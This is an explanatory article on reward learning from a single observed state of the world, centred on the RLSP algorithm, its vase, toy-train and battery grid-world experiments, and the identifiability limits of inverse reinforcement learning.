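# What a Single Observed State of the World Can Reveal About Human Preferences

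## Reading preferences from the state of the world

Learning preferences from the state of the world is an approach in artificial intelligence in which a system infers what people want from the surroundings they have been living or working in, without having watched them act. People move, protect and use up the things around them, so a room that someone has occupied for a while contains evidence of their preferences. The approach belongs to reward learning, the study of how machines can acquire goals from evidence about people instead of from a complete written specification.

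Its standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in the way. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and the objective includes no penalty for breaking things. Leaving the vase out of the objective has the same effect as giving it no value. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot could also damage walls, electrical sockets and much else, and nobody can list every kind of damage.

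It is easy to overlook harms that a robot's objective doesn't mention. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) asked readers to imagine a robot waiter that earns one point for each dish it serves, and to think of what might go wrong. Their list, which they call incomplete, includes dirt on the furniture, a toppled cabinet of wine bottles, and dishes split into smaller ones so that the robot can serve more of them. The problem also arises in software agents built on language models. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether such agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals when the task objectives never mention that harm.

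*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a robot can infer instructions a person left out from the state of the room. In its example, a woman named Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break vases on the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still whole. She would have broken it already if she wanted it broken, and would probably have walked into it by now if she didn't care. Most likely she has been taking care to avoid it, so the robot can infer that it should not break the vase either.

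The same reasoning works for other household evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, mention shoes in a neat row by the entrance, which someone must have put effort into arranging, and a pristine carpet beside a paved path, which people must have avoided on purpose. Amodei and colleagues had already suggested that side effects tend to be bad because they disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences. Shah and colleagues turned that suggestion into a method for inferring preferences. Shah later argued in a dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, that the method is particularly well suited to learning what should not be changed. This is useful because people tend not to mention preferences that their surroundings already satisfy.

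People also want things that no human effort produced, such as oxygen in the atmosphere, and an inference from human effort will miss these preferences. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes two processes that can make the present state informative about what people want. One is past human activity, and the other is evolution, which fitted human desires to the planet. The method of Shah and colleagues uses only the traces of human activity.

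Work on tidying robots uses a looser form of the idea. The robot in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) decides where to put new objects by looking at those already in place, and it can also use earlier observations of how the user arranged things. Shah and colleagues set a harder problem, in which the robot gets only one snapshot.

### States, features and rewards

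The formal version models Alice's room as a Markov decision process, a standard description of step-by-step decision-making. At each step the world is in some state, which specifies everything relevant about the situation. Alice takes an action, and the dynamics give the probability of each possible next state. She acts for T steps from a starting state, and T is called the horizon. The full sequence of states and actions is her trajectory. The robot sees only the last state, called the observed state and written s0 because the robot counts time from there.

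A feature is a measurable aspect of a state. In the vase room the features are the number of broken vases, whether someone is standing on a carpet, and whether someone is at each of the doors. Each feature f has a weight θ, positive if Alice wants more of it and negative if she wants less, and the reward function adds them up:

r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

For example, if broken vases have a weight of −5 and being at the purple door has a weight of +1, standing at the door beside one broken vase scores −4. In this setting, knowing Alice's preferences means knowing θ. Inferring θ from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and it normally starts from whole trajectories. Shah and colleagues call their problem IRL from a single state.

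Any such inference needs a model of how wishes lead to actions. If Alice always did the best thing, a single slip would rule out her true preferences altogether. The usual remedy is to assume that she is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she chooses better options more often, but not always:

P(option) = exp(β × value of option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all her options

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she chooses the best option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she picks the best option nearly every time. With β = 1 and two options, she takes the better one 73 per cent of the time if it is worth one unit more, and 95 per cent of the time if it is worth three more. Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann formula as the distribution that assumes the least if we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available.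 A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

When an action has later consequences, its "value" is the total reward Alice can expect from that point on, given that her later choices will be noisy in the same way. Shah and colleagues leave out β. This doesn't limit the model, because doubling every weight in θ has the same effect on Alice's choices as doubling β.

### The likelihood of a single state

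Suppose for a moment that the robot knew Alice's weights θ. It could then compute the probability of any trajectory τ by multiplying along it: the probability of the starting state, then at each step the probability that Alice picks the action she picks, times the probability that the dynamics lead from there to the next state. Ordinary IRL looks for the weights that make the observed trajectories most probable. With only the last state to go on, the robot has to allow for every past that could have led to it:

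p(s0 | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summed over every trajectory τ that ends in s0

The likelihood of the observed state under the weights θ is the total probability of all the ways a person with those weights could have produced it.

To illustrate the sum, suppose Alice has three equally long routes to a door, one over a carpet, one over bare floor and one straight through the vase. If she cares only about reaching the door, each route has probability 1/3. Two of them leave the vase whole, so the likelihood of finding her at the door with an intact vase is 2/3. If breaking the vase lowers her reward by three units, the two safe routes together have probability 2/(2 + e⁻³), or about 0.98. The intact vase is therefore more likely under the second set of weights, but only by a factor of about 1.5, because she made a single walk. We can learn almost nothing from it about whether she likes carpets, because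 the room looks the same whichever safe route she took.

To get from likelihoods to beliefs, the robot starts with a prior, its belief about θ before looking, and multiplies it by the likelihood to obtain the posterior, its belief afterwards:

p(θ | s0) ∝ p(s0 | θ) × p(θ)

If every θ gives the observed state the same likelihood, the posterior equals the prior and the robot learns nothing from the observation. Often several θ fit the state equally well, and the robot cannot use the posterior to choose among them.

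Computing the sum by brute force is feasible only in the smallest worlds. In a grid where Alice can step in four directions or stand still, ten steps allow 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, action sequences, and the robot would have to repeat the sum for each candidate θ. Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), finds the best-fitting weights without listing every trajectory.

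Jeon and colleagues write the likelihood differently. They treat the final state as if Alice had chosen it from all possible states, and they score each state by the average reward of the trajectories that lead to it. Their formula resembles the one above but is not equivalent, because it averages the rewards before applying the exponential. Here, "likelihood" means the formula of Shah and colleagues, which is closer to how a person changes a room, one action at a time.

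### What the calculation takes for granted

The robot cannot evaluate p(s0 | θ) from the snapshot alone. Someone has to supply six further things:

- the dynamics, which Shah and colleagues gave the robot in full for each of their small grid worlds;
- the features, which they wrote by hand (a wish about something that no feature measures cannot appear in θ at all);
- the starting state, or at least a probability for each state in which Alice might have begun (they tried both an exactly known start and one where every state was equally likely);
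- the horizon T, since a person who arrived two steps ago has had little opportunity to change anything;
- a model of Alice's rationality, here the Boltzmann formula;
- a prior over θ, for which they used a bell curve that makes very large weights improbable in advance.

The dynamics matter most directly because they separate what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. One of the test rooms contains a toy train that runs around a track by itself. RLSP puts no weight on any particular position of the train, even though the position keeps changing, because Alice's preferences do not explain where the train is. A robot that did not know the train moves on its own could conclude that Alice had parked it where she wanted it. Similarly, dust settles without anyone's effort, so a dusty vase is likely under most reward functions and is poor evidence for any of them. A robot can discount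 the dust only if it knows how dust behaves.

Apples in a basket near a tree suggest that Alice wants apples only because, as Shah and Krasheninnikov put it, they "didn't walk into the basket themselves". If apples regularly dropped from the branches into baskets below, the same scene would be about equally likely whatever Alice wanted. A robot cannot tell from a single state whether apples do this, because one state doesn't show how things change. Shah and Krasheninnikov expect that a robot in a realistic environment would have to learn the dynamics while acting, and improve its reconstruction of the past as it learned.

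### Penalising change instead

A rival approach subtracts a penalty from the robot's reward when the robot changes too much, without trying to infer what people want. The simplest version, which Shah and colleagues call the deviation baseline, penalises any difference between the current features and those of the observed state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines another penalty, relative reachability, as the average loss in how easily the robot can reach each possible state, compared with a baseline such as the state that would have arisen had the robot done nothing.

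Both penalties protect the vase. They also rely on the same observation as RLSP. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that penalising change is a sensible rough stand-in for human wishes only if the world already suits people fairly well. Because these methods don't infer preferences, they also penalise changes that people would welcome. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a robot that goes out and buys coffee because making it would have an "impact" on the water and the coffee maker. Krakovna and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that a robot told to make an omelette will still break the eggs if the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. This doesn't help with changes that Alice would welcome but forgot to request.

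### The repeated-choice model

The full likelihood is hard to work through by hand, even for a small room, but a much simpler model shows where most of the ambiguities come from.

Suppose that Alice has k separate chances to change one feature, for example to break a vase or clear away a pile of clothes. She values the feature as it stands at v, compared with how it would be after the change, so v is negative if she dislikes it. Changing it would cost her effort c. At each chance she has two options: leaving the feature alone is worth v, and changing it is worth −c. (Where change is the easier course, as when the shortest path runs through the vase, c is negative.) The Boltzmann formula gives the probability that she leaves it alone:

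exp(βv) / (exp(βv) + exp(−βc)) = σ(β(v + c)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. Once Alice has changed the feature, it stays changed. It therefore survives only if she leaves it alone every time:

P(feature survives) = σ(β(v + c))ᵏ

This is a simple case of the single-state likelihood. The feature stays intact only if Alice passes up all k chances to change it, so the sum over trajectories for an intact feature has one term. The probability of a changed feature is 1 − σ(β(v + c))ᵏ, the sum over the k histories in which she changes it at the first chance, the second, and so on.

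When β = 1 and c = 1, and Alice values the feature at v = 2, she leaves it alone with probability 0.95 at each chance. It then survives five chances with probability 0.78 and twenty with probability 0.38. If she is indifferent to it (v = 0), only the effort holds her back. She leaves it alone with probability 0.73 at each chance, and the survival probabilities fall to 0.21 and 0.002.

This teaching model is simpler than RLSP in important ways. Alice judges each choice on its own here, whereas in RLSP she also weighs what it will lead to over the remaining steps. The model also takes k, the number of times she comes near the vase, as given. In RLSP that number depends on where she started, where she was going and how long she had, and the algorithm has to work all of that out from the dynamics.

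## The unbroken vase: inferring care from what survived

The simplest grid world in which Shah and colleagues tested RLSP is Alice's room. The vase stands in the middle, on the robot's shortest path to the purple door, and carpets cover some of the squares. Alice has already crossed the room to a different door. In the main version of the experiment, the robot knows where she started and where she ended up.

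RLSP infers from this one state a negative weight on broken vases and a small positive weight on carpets. A robot that adds those weights to its instructions walks around the vase, while a robot that follows the instructions alone takes the short path and breaks the vase.

The vase weight is correct, but the carpet weight is spurious. Paths to the door at the top of the room usually cross carpet, so most of the walks that fit both the known start and the intact vase include some carpet. RLSP wrongly infers from this that Alice prefers carpet, which Shah and colleagues call overfitting. The carpet weight dropped to almost zero when they let the robot consider every possible starting state, because many of the extra walks avoid the carpets.

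Both change penalties also protect the vase in this room. The deviation baseline does so because breaking the vase would change the number of broken vases, and relative reachability because breaking it would make every state with an intact vase permanently unreachable. The vase room is therefore good evidence that RLSP can recover a forgotten preference, but not that inferring preferences works better than penalising change.

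### The toy train

Shah and colleagues' second room adds the toy train, which breaks if anyone steps on it. New features indicate whether the train is broken and which of its possible positions it occupies. The robot's instructions still mention only the purple door, although Alice would also mind a broken train.

This time the deviation baseline fails. Every step the train takes from its observed position adds to the penalty, so the robot breaks the train at once to keep it in place. RLSP gives broken trains a negative weight and the train's position no weight, so the robot walks over a carpet to the door and leaves both the vase and the train alone. Relative reachability produces the same path, since the train would have kept running unharmed if the robot had done nothing.

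Krakovna and colleagues use the term "interference" for the deviation baseline's mistake, and they studied it in a simulated restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the robot can reach its goal equally fast with or without knocking the dish off the belt. Robots with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time. Robots given a relative reachability penalty, measured against the starting state, knocked it off, because the starting state can't be restored once the customer eats the sushi. The interference disappeared when Krakovna and colleagues measured the same penalty against a world in which the robot does nothing.

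They expected the method of Shah and colleagues to interfere too, because it also uses the starting state as its baseline. It didn't interfere in the train room, because the known dynamics already account for the train's position. But the train is a weak test of the prediction, since it keeps moving along its track, whereas sushi is gone once someone has eaten it.

After two rooms, then, RLSP has beaten the crude penalty and tied with the careful one.

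### How RLSP simulates the past

Shah and Krasheninnikov introduce the algorithm by first describing one that would be impossible to run. It would simulate everything Alice might have done under every conceivable reward function, and keep the reward functions whose simulations end in states compatible with the observed one. RLSP gets a similar result by starting from one guess at the weights θ and improving it repeatedly. In each round, it computes how Alice would behave under the current guess, then which way to move the guess.

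The first part runs backwards from the last step. Let Q be the value of taking action a in state s at step t, and let V be the value of being in s at all:

Q_t(s, a) = r(s) + the average of V_{t+1} over the states that a might lead to

V_t(s) = ln Σ exp(Q_t(s, a)), summed over all actions a

P_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))

V is zero after the last step, so the robot can compute the values by working backwards from the last step to the start. The final line is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. An ordinary planner would set V to the value of the best action, and the logarithm is a softened version of that maximum. If one action is worth 5 and another 1, V is 5.02. If both are worth 5, V is 5.69, and the extra 0.69 comes from having two good options. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the same model as a person who collects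 reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions. Under this model, imperfect actions can be explained as random mistakes.

The second part needs the gradient of the log-likelihood, which measures how fast the fit improves as each weight rises. If the robot had watched Alice's whole trajectory in a world without chance events, the gradient would be the feature totals along her actual path minus the expected totals under the model for someone who starts in the same place with the current weights. If she crossed more carpet than expected, the carpet weight goes up.

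The robot did not watch her, so it averages over the pasts she might have had:

∇ ln p(s0 | θ) = Σ p(τ | s0, θ) × ∇ ln p(τ | θ)

Each trajectory τ contributes its own gradient, weighted by its probability given the observed state and the current guess. Trajectories that end in any other state get no weight. This rule is a case of Fisher's identity, which is much older than RLSP and holds for any model with hidden variables. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) gives the general form.

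If the current guess in the earlier example is that Alice cares only about reaching the door, the three routes (carpet, bare floor and vase) are equally likely. The intact vase rules out the third route, leaving two possible pasts with a probability of 1/2 each. Neither contains a broken vase, while the average across all three routes is 1/3, so the gradient for broken vases is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3, and the weight on broken vases falls. One of the two remaining pasts crosses the carpet, compared with one of the three original routes, so the gradient for carpets is 1/2 − 1/3 = +1/6, and the carpet weight rises.

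RLSP can give carpet a spurious weight even when carpet is no more common than bare floor. Ruling out the vase route makes every other route more likely than the model expected, so RLSP gives positive weight to the features on those routes. Had bare floor been a feature, it would have received the same +1/6. With a normal prior of standard deviation 1 on each weight, the weights in the three-route example settle at about −0.26 for broken vases and +0.14 for carpets, so the spurious preference for carpet is about half as strong as the real concern for the vase.

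More careful arithmetic can't remove this confound, because the walks that avoid the vase do contain more carpet, but different evidence can. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) keeps the robot's motion fixed while a person rearranges the scene, so that only the moved object can explain the edit. It shows that such edits separate features that corrections to the robot's motion leave confounded. But someone has to make the edits, whereas learning from the observed state was appealing because it required no further work from Alice.

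*Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the gradient as a move towards what the person must have done and away from what she would do under the current reward function. Suppose the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken. The vase is whole in every simulated past that fits the observed state, but in simulations run forwards from the start of those pasts, Alice usually breaks it. This mismatch lowers the weight on broken vases, and the updates stop when the backward and forward simulations agree.

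The inference has to correct for luck. If Alice squeezes past the vase and it wobbles but happens not to fall, the model should evaluate her action by the outcomes she could have expected, because she didn't know the vase would stay up. RLSP's gradient does this by comparing the state that followed each action with all the states that might have followed. Ordinary IRL doesn't need this correction when it has many recorded trajectories, because good and bad luck cancel out. Shah and colleagues had only one state, so they derived the gradient exactly.

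### Adding up the pasts without listing them

Averaging over every past sounds as hopeless as simulating every reward function. What saves RLSP is that two paths which arrive in the same state at the same step have identical prospects from then on, so the algorithm can merge them. It stores three quantities for each state and step:

- F, the feature totals Alice can expect from that state onwards, which it computes backwards from the end;
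- p, the probability that she is in that state at that step;
- G, the gradient contributions of all the paths that lead there, each multiplied by its path's probability.

It computes p and G forwards from the starting state. At each step it also needs g(s, a), the change in Alice's expected feature totals when she picks action a. This is f(s), plus the average of F over the states a might lead to, minus F(s). The update for G is then

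G_{t+1}(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P_t(a | s) × [p_t(s) × g_t(s, a) + G_t(s)], summed over all s and a

The bracket holds the new contribution from this step and everything carried over from earlier ones. When the forward pass reaches the present, the gradient is G(s0)/p(s0). Dividing by p(s0) turns a sum over all the paths that end in the observed state into an average over them.

A five-by-five room with one vase, whole or broken, has 50 states. With five actions and ten steps, each forward pass takes about 2,500 updates, far fewer than the nearly ten million possible action sequences. But the number of states doubles with each added breakable object, which is the main reason the experiments are so small. The same room with ten vases has 25,600 states.

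RLSP produces a single best set of weights. Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that samples from the whole posterior and so could flag features whose weights are uncertain. The carpet would probably be one. This version was slower and noisier in early trials, and they did not test it further.

### How the evidence grows

An intact vase is informative only to the extent that it could have been broken. If β = 1 and c = 0 in the repeated-choice model, breaking the vase is neither easier nor harder than leaving it alone, and the vase survives k chances to break it with probability σ(v)ᵏ.

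Each time they have a chance to break the vase, an indifferent person (v = 0) spares it 50 per cent of the time, a person who cares about it (v = 2) 88 per cent, and a person who wants it broken (v = −2) 12 per cent. Each time the vase survives, the evidence therefore favours caring over indifference by a factor of 0.88/0.5, or 1.76, and these factors multiply over repeated chances.

| Chances to break the vase (k) | Caring (v = 2) against indifference (v = 0) | Upper limit for any v against indifference | Caring (v = 2) against wanting it broken (v = −2) |
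|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 8 | 403 |
| 10 | 288 | 1,024 | about 485 million |

If the person had no chance to break the vase, the ratio is 1 and the robot learns nothing from finding it whole. The upper limit in the third column is 2ᵏ, because an indifferent person leaves the vase whole through k chances with probability 1/2ᵏ, while someone who would never break it leaves it whole with probability 1. So after a single chance, an unbroken vase can favor care over indifference by a factor of at most 2.

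The last column grows much faster. Passing up one chance to break the vase is already fair evidence that someone doesn't want to break it, but ruling out indifference takes several such chances.

These figures hold only for c = 0. In Alice's room the vase stands on the shortest path, so she has to take a detour to spare it, which makes its survival stronger evidence that she cares about it. If the detour lowers the reward by one unit (c = −1), an indifferent person spares the vase only 27 per cent of the time, and each survival favours v = 2 over indifference by a factor of 2.7 instead of 1.8.

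### How much she cares

The table compares a few fixed values of v, but RLSP has to choose among all possible values, and here the likelihood alone gives an absurd answer. The survival probability σ(v)ᵏ always increases with v, so the value that best fits the intact vase is infinite.

The gradient has the same problem. In this model it equals k(1 − σ(v)), which is the number of times Alice spared the vase, k, minus the expected number under the model, kσ(v). It shrinks as v grows but never reaches zero, so gradient ascent will keep raising v until someone stops the program.

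Statisticians call this separation. It occurs in logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes with the same σ function, whenever the predictors sort the outcomes perfectly. Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008), in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, found it in American election surveys. None of the black respondents in the 1964 data supported the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, so the best-fitting coefficient for race that year was minus infinity. Their software still printed a finite number, which reflected only how many rounds of fitting it had run. Adding a prior made the 1964 estimate reasonable and left the estimates for other years almost unchanged.

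The prior in RLSP serves the same purpose. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation s pulls the estimate back towards zero with a force of v/s². The most probable v is the point where the two forces balance:

k(1 − σ(v)) = v/s²

| | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 chance | 0.40 | 1.56 |
| 10 chances | 1.63 | 3.28 |

After one chance, tripling the prior's standard deviation moves the estimate from 0.40 to 1.56. Keeping the narrow prior and collecting ten times as much evidence moves it to 1.63. The results are close because the evidence and the prior affect the estimate only through the product k × s², as multiplying both sides of the equation by s² shows. Tripling the standard deviation therefore has exactly the same effect on the estimate as nine times as many chances.

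The direction of the preference depends much less on the prior than its strength does. After ten chances, the posterior probability that v is positive exceeds 99 per cent under both priors, although the most probable strength differs by a factor of two. After one chance, that probability is about two in three with the narrow prior and five in six with the wide one, so with very little evidence even the direction depends somewhat on the prior. The likelihood provides little information about strength because people who care a lot and people who care enormously leave almost identical rooms behind. If the vase survives ten chances, the likelihood is 3 times as high for v = 4 as for v = 2, but only 1.2 times as high for v = 8 as for v = 4.

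The strength of the inferred preference matters when the robot has to weigh the vase against something else. Suppose that walking around it reduces the robot's reward by two units, and that the robot counts Alice's units and its own equally. After ten chances, a robot with the narrow prior values the vase at 1.63 and walks through it, while a robot with the wide prior, seeing the same room, values it at 3.28 and takes the detour. Shah and colleagues note the same dependence in RLSP, where a wider prior lets the inferred weights grow larger and so gives the robot's explicit instructions less influence.

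A prior that looks neutral about rewards can still favour some kinds of behaviour over others, so neutrality about rewards doesn't settle which prior to use. The wide prior seems to assume less than the narrow one, but it puts 46 per cent of its probability on people who make the same choice more than nine times in ten, whether that choice is to spare the vase or to smash it. The narrow prior puts about 3 per cent on them. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) finds the same kind of bias in a standard IRL prior, which treats all rewards within fixed bounds as equally likely, and proposes alternative priors that do not favour some behaviours over others.

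The shape of the prior matters too. Gelman and colleagues recommend a Cauchy distribution, which resembles a bell curve but leaves more room for very large values. In *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015), Ghosh, Li and Mitra proved that under this prior the posterior average does not exist for any predictor that separates the outcomes on its own. A vase that survived every chance is the simplest case. Its most probable v is finite, but the average is infinite, no matter how few chances Alice had. The sampling version of RLSP outputs an average, so it would fail under a Cauchy prior. Shah and colleagues' normal prior avoids this problem, and Ghosh and colleagues also found that normal priors gave more reasonable magnitudes under separation.

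The best way to choose the width is probably to ask what it implies about people. Gelman and colleagues justify their default by noting that a shift of 5 on the logistic scale takes a probability from 0.01 to 0.5, and that effects that large are rare in the data they work with. They may be more common with vases. Someone with v = 5 still breaks the vase about one time in 150, and a homeowner who steps around a vase in a narrow hallway several times a day breaks it far less often than that. A designer who knows roughly how reliable people are with their belongings can build that into the prior, but has to learn it from somewhere other than the room.

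## The missing battery: why several reward functions fit one state

It is fairly clear from the unbroken vase what Alice cares about, but not how much. Shah and colleagues built another room in which what she cares about is uncertain too. They started from the toy-train room, took out the vases and carpets, made the train unbreakable and added two batteries. The train stops after ten steps unless it gets a new battery, and the room has no others. The features are the number of batteries, whether the train is running, each position of the train and each door. Alice started with both batteries in the room, and the robot finds one battery and a running train.

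In this experiment Alice wants the train to run and the robot to be at the purple door. The robot's instructions include both wishes in the easy variant but only the door in the hard one. A robot that just follows its instructions succeeds in the easy variant and lets the train run down in the hard one. Both change penalties count using a battery as a side effect, so they pass the easy variant only if the designer keeps the penalty small, and they fail the hard one. RLSP passes both variants, so it clearly beats relative reachability here after tying with it in the train room. The RLSP robot picks up the remaining battery, waits at the purple door, and leaves only to deliver the battery to the train.

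The inferred reward is less impressive than the behaviour. RLSP correctly infers that Alice wants the train to run, but wrongly infers that she also dislikes batteries. Shah and colleagues explain that the two preferences are "nearly indistinguishable", because either would lead her to put a battery into the train. The mistake does no harm in this room because the train is the only place to put a battery, so a robot rewarded only for reducing the number of batteries would probably put them in the train too. The hard variant is therefore good evidence that RLSP finds a reward that works in Alice's room, but weak evidence that it finds her actual reasons.

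Not knowing the starting state helps only a little. When Shah and colleagues gave every starting state equal probability, one battery might have been gone before Alice arrived, so the inferred dislike of batteries became slightly smaller but did not disappear.

### Splitting the credit

The repeated-choice model shows where the spurious dislike comes from. Suppose Alice has one chance to put a battery into the train, and doing so takes no effort. Let a be the value she places on a running train and b her dislike of a spare battery. Using the battery makes the train run and leaves no spare, so with β = 1 she uses it with probability σ(a + b).

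The likelihood depends on a and b only through their sum. A person uses the battery 88 per cent of the time if a = 2 and b = 0, if a = 0 and b = 2, or if a = 5 and b = −3. In the last case, the person values spare batteries but values the train more.

The prior therefore has to divide the credit. With a standard normal prior on each weight, the most probable values satisfy

1 − σ(a + b) = a = b

which gives about 0.34 each. The even split comes entirely from the prior. If the designer had thought strong feelings about batteries unlikely, and had given b a standard deviation of 1/3 instead of 1, the estimates would be 0.39 for the train and 0.04 for the dislike of batteries. In general the credit divides in proportion to the prior variances.

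More evidence of the same kind doesn't help. If Alice had ten such chances and used a battery every time, both estimates would rise to 1.06 and the split would stay even.

The full posterior is less misleading than the single best estimate. Under the standard normal prior, the difference a − b has the same distribution before and after the observation, so the observation gives no information about which reason mattered more. The probability that Alice dislikes spare batteries at all rises only from 50 to about 65 per cent. RLSP outputs one set of weights, so its robot acts on a dislike of 0.34 without any measure of how uncertain that estimate is.

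### A house with no train

Suppose the robot takes these weights to a house that has a drawer full of batteries and no train. The weight on running trains has no effect there, but the weight on batteries still does. The robot gains 0.34 for each battery it gets rid of, so it will empty the drawer into the bin if that takes less than 0.34 of effort per battery. A robot that had assigned all the reward to running the train would leave the drawer alone, even though both robots would have put batteries in the train in Alice's house.

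Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this kind of failure to a criticism by the economist Robert Lucas. People's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a reward that fits their current behaviour may not predict what they would do elsewhere. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a strict condition for rewards that depend on the state and the action. The learned reward must match the true one up to a constant to carry over to new environments.

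To separate a from b, the robot needs a situation where the two preferences would lead Alice to act differently. Suppose the original room also had a waste bin, and Alice had one effortless chance to throw the remaining battery away. She left it where it was, a choice with probability σ(−b). Adding this observation changes the estimates to 0.41 for the train and −0.07 for the dislike of batteries. This removes the false preference, which ten more batteries in the train could not do.

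Watching Alice in another house would also work. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call an ambiguity "experimental" if it exists only because the observer has seen too few environments. They show that an observer who can freely choose the environments needs only a few to remove it. Cao and colleagues find that two are typically enough if their dynamics differ enough, or if the person is more patient in one than in the other. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether the dynamics differ enough, using a matrix the observer can build from the two environments.

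These results assume that the observer learns the person's whole way of behaving in each environment. A robot that sees only one snapshot per house learns much less from each visit.

### From a policy to a snapshot

A policy gives the probability of every action in every state. Together with the dynamics and the starting state, it determines the distribution of final states. A single final state is one draw from that distribution. A robot would learn the whole distribution if it visited endless copies of the house, each left by a person with the same preferences.

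*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves that anything computed from a source of evidence inherits all of that source's ambiguity. So if two reward functions produce the same policy, they give every final state the same probability, and no number of snapshots from the same environment can tell them apart.

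The converse is false. If we remove the vase from the earlier example, where the routes to the door are equally long, someone who loves carpet and someone who hates it follow different policies but both end up at the door. Only an observer who watched them walk could tell them apart.

Observing a single state instead of the distribution loses still more information. Suppose there are two batteries and Alice has two chances to use one, each time doing so with probability p = σ(a + b). The probability that exactly one battery is left is 2p(1 − p). If a + b = 1, p is 0.73, and if a + b = −1, p is 0.27. Both give the observed state a probability of 0.39, so the robot can't tell from one snapshot with one battery missing whether a + b is even positive. The two cases would be easy to distinguish in many copies of the house, because no batteries would be left in 53 per cent of them if a + b = 1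 and in 7 per cent if a + b = −1.

Cao and colleagues count how much of a reward function a policy leaves undetermined. In a room with 50 states and five actions, a reward function that depends on both consists of 250 numbers. The action probabilities in each state have to add up to 1, so a policy that stays the same over time supplies four independent numbers per state, or 200 in total, and leaves 50 undetermined. The distribution of final states supplies at most 49. The robot in the battery room sees only one final state, which gives it a single likelihood for each candidate reward function.

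### What full behaviour leaves open

Even complete knowledge of a policy does not identify a unique reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024) find this intuitive in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because people can do the same thing for different reasons. But the known equivalences between reward functions are quite specific, and RLSP rules out some of them by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the current state.

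The simplest way to get another reward function that fits the same state is to add a constant to the reward of every state, which changes none of Alice's choices. A weighted sum of features usually can't include such a constant, but it can in the battery room. The room has one feature for each position of the train, and the train is always in exactly one position, so giving all of these features the same extra weight adds a constant to the reward. This extra weight doesn't affect the likelihood, and the prior sets it to zero.

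A constant reward function causes more trouble in ordinary IRL. As Amin and Singh note, it makes every policy optimal, so an observer who assumes perfect rationality can never rule it out. The Boltzmann model handles this better because it predicts that someone with a constant reward acts at random, and the robot can compare that prediction with the state it observes.

Similarly, doubling every reward does not change how a perfectly rational person behaves, but it does change how a Boltzmann-rational person behaves. Whatever features are chosen, a robot can recover the scale of the rewards only if it knows β. Otherwise, it may mistake reliable choices for strong preferences.

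The least obvious equivalence is potential shaping. Suppose that someone pays Alice five units whenever she picks up a battery and charges her five whenever she lets go of it. She has no new reason to carry batteries around, since she can't keep the payment. In general, choose any number Φ(s) for each state and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

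where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. When we add up the discounted rewards along a path, the intermediate terms cancel. What remains is a term for the starting state, which Alice can't change, and one for the final state, which vanishes if the path never ends or if Φ is zero at the end.

The main result is that two rewards on states and actions produce the same policy exactly when they differ by a potential-shaping term, averaged over the possible next states. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces it to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar. The 50 undetermined numbers in the example are the values of Φ, one per state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and finite horizons, where the reward can also vary freely in situations the person never reaches.

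Most potential-shaping terms depend on where an action leads, so a reward that depends only on the current state can't include them. Skalse and colleagues conclude that this restriction reduces potential shaping but doesn't eliminate it, and that requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of features may reduce it further. According to Kang, a state-only reward is determined up to a constant if and only if no non-constant Φ produces a shaping term that is the same for every action. For example, Alice can't affect the clock on the wall, so a preference for noon would add the same total reward to every path she could take, and her actions wouldn't reveal it.

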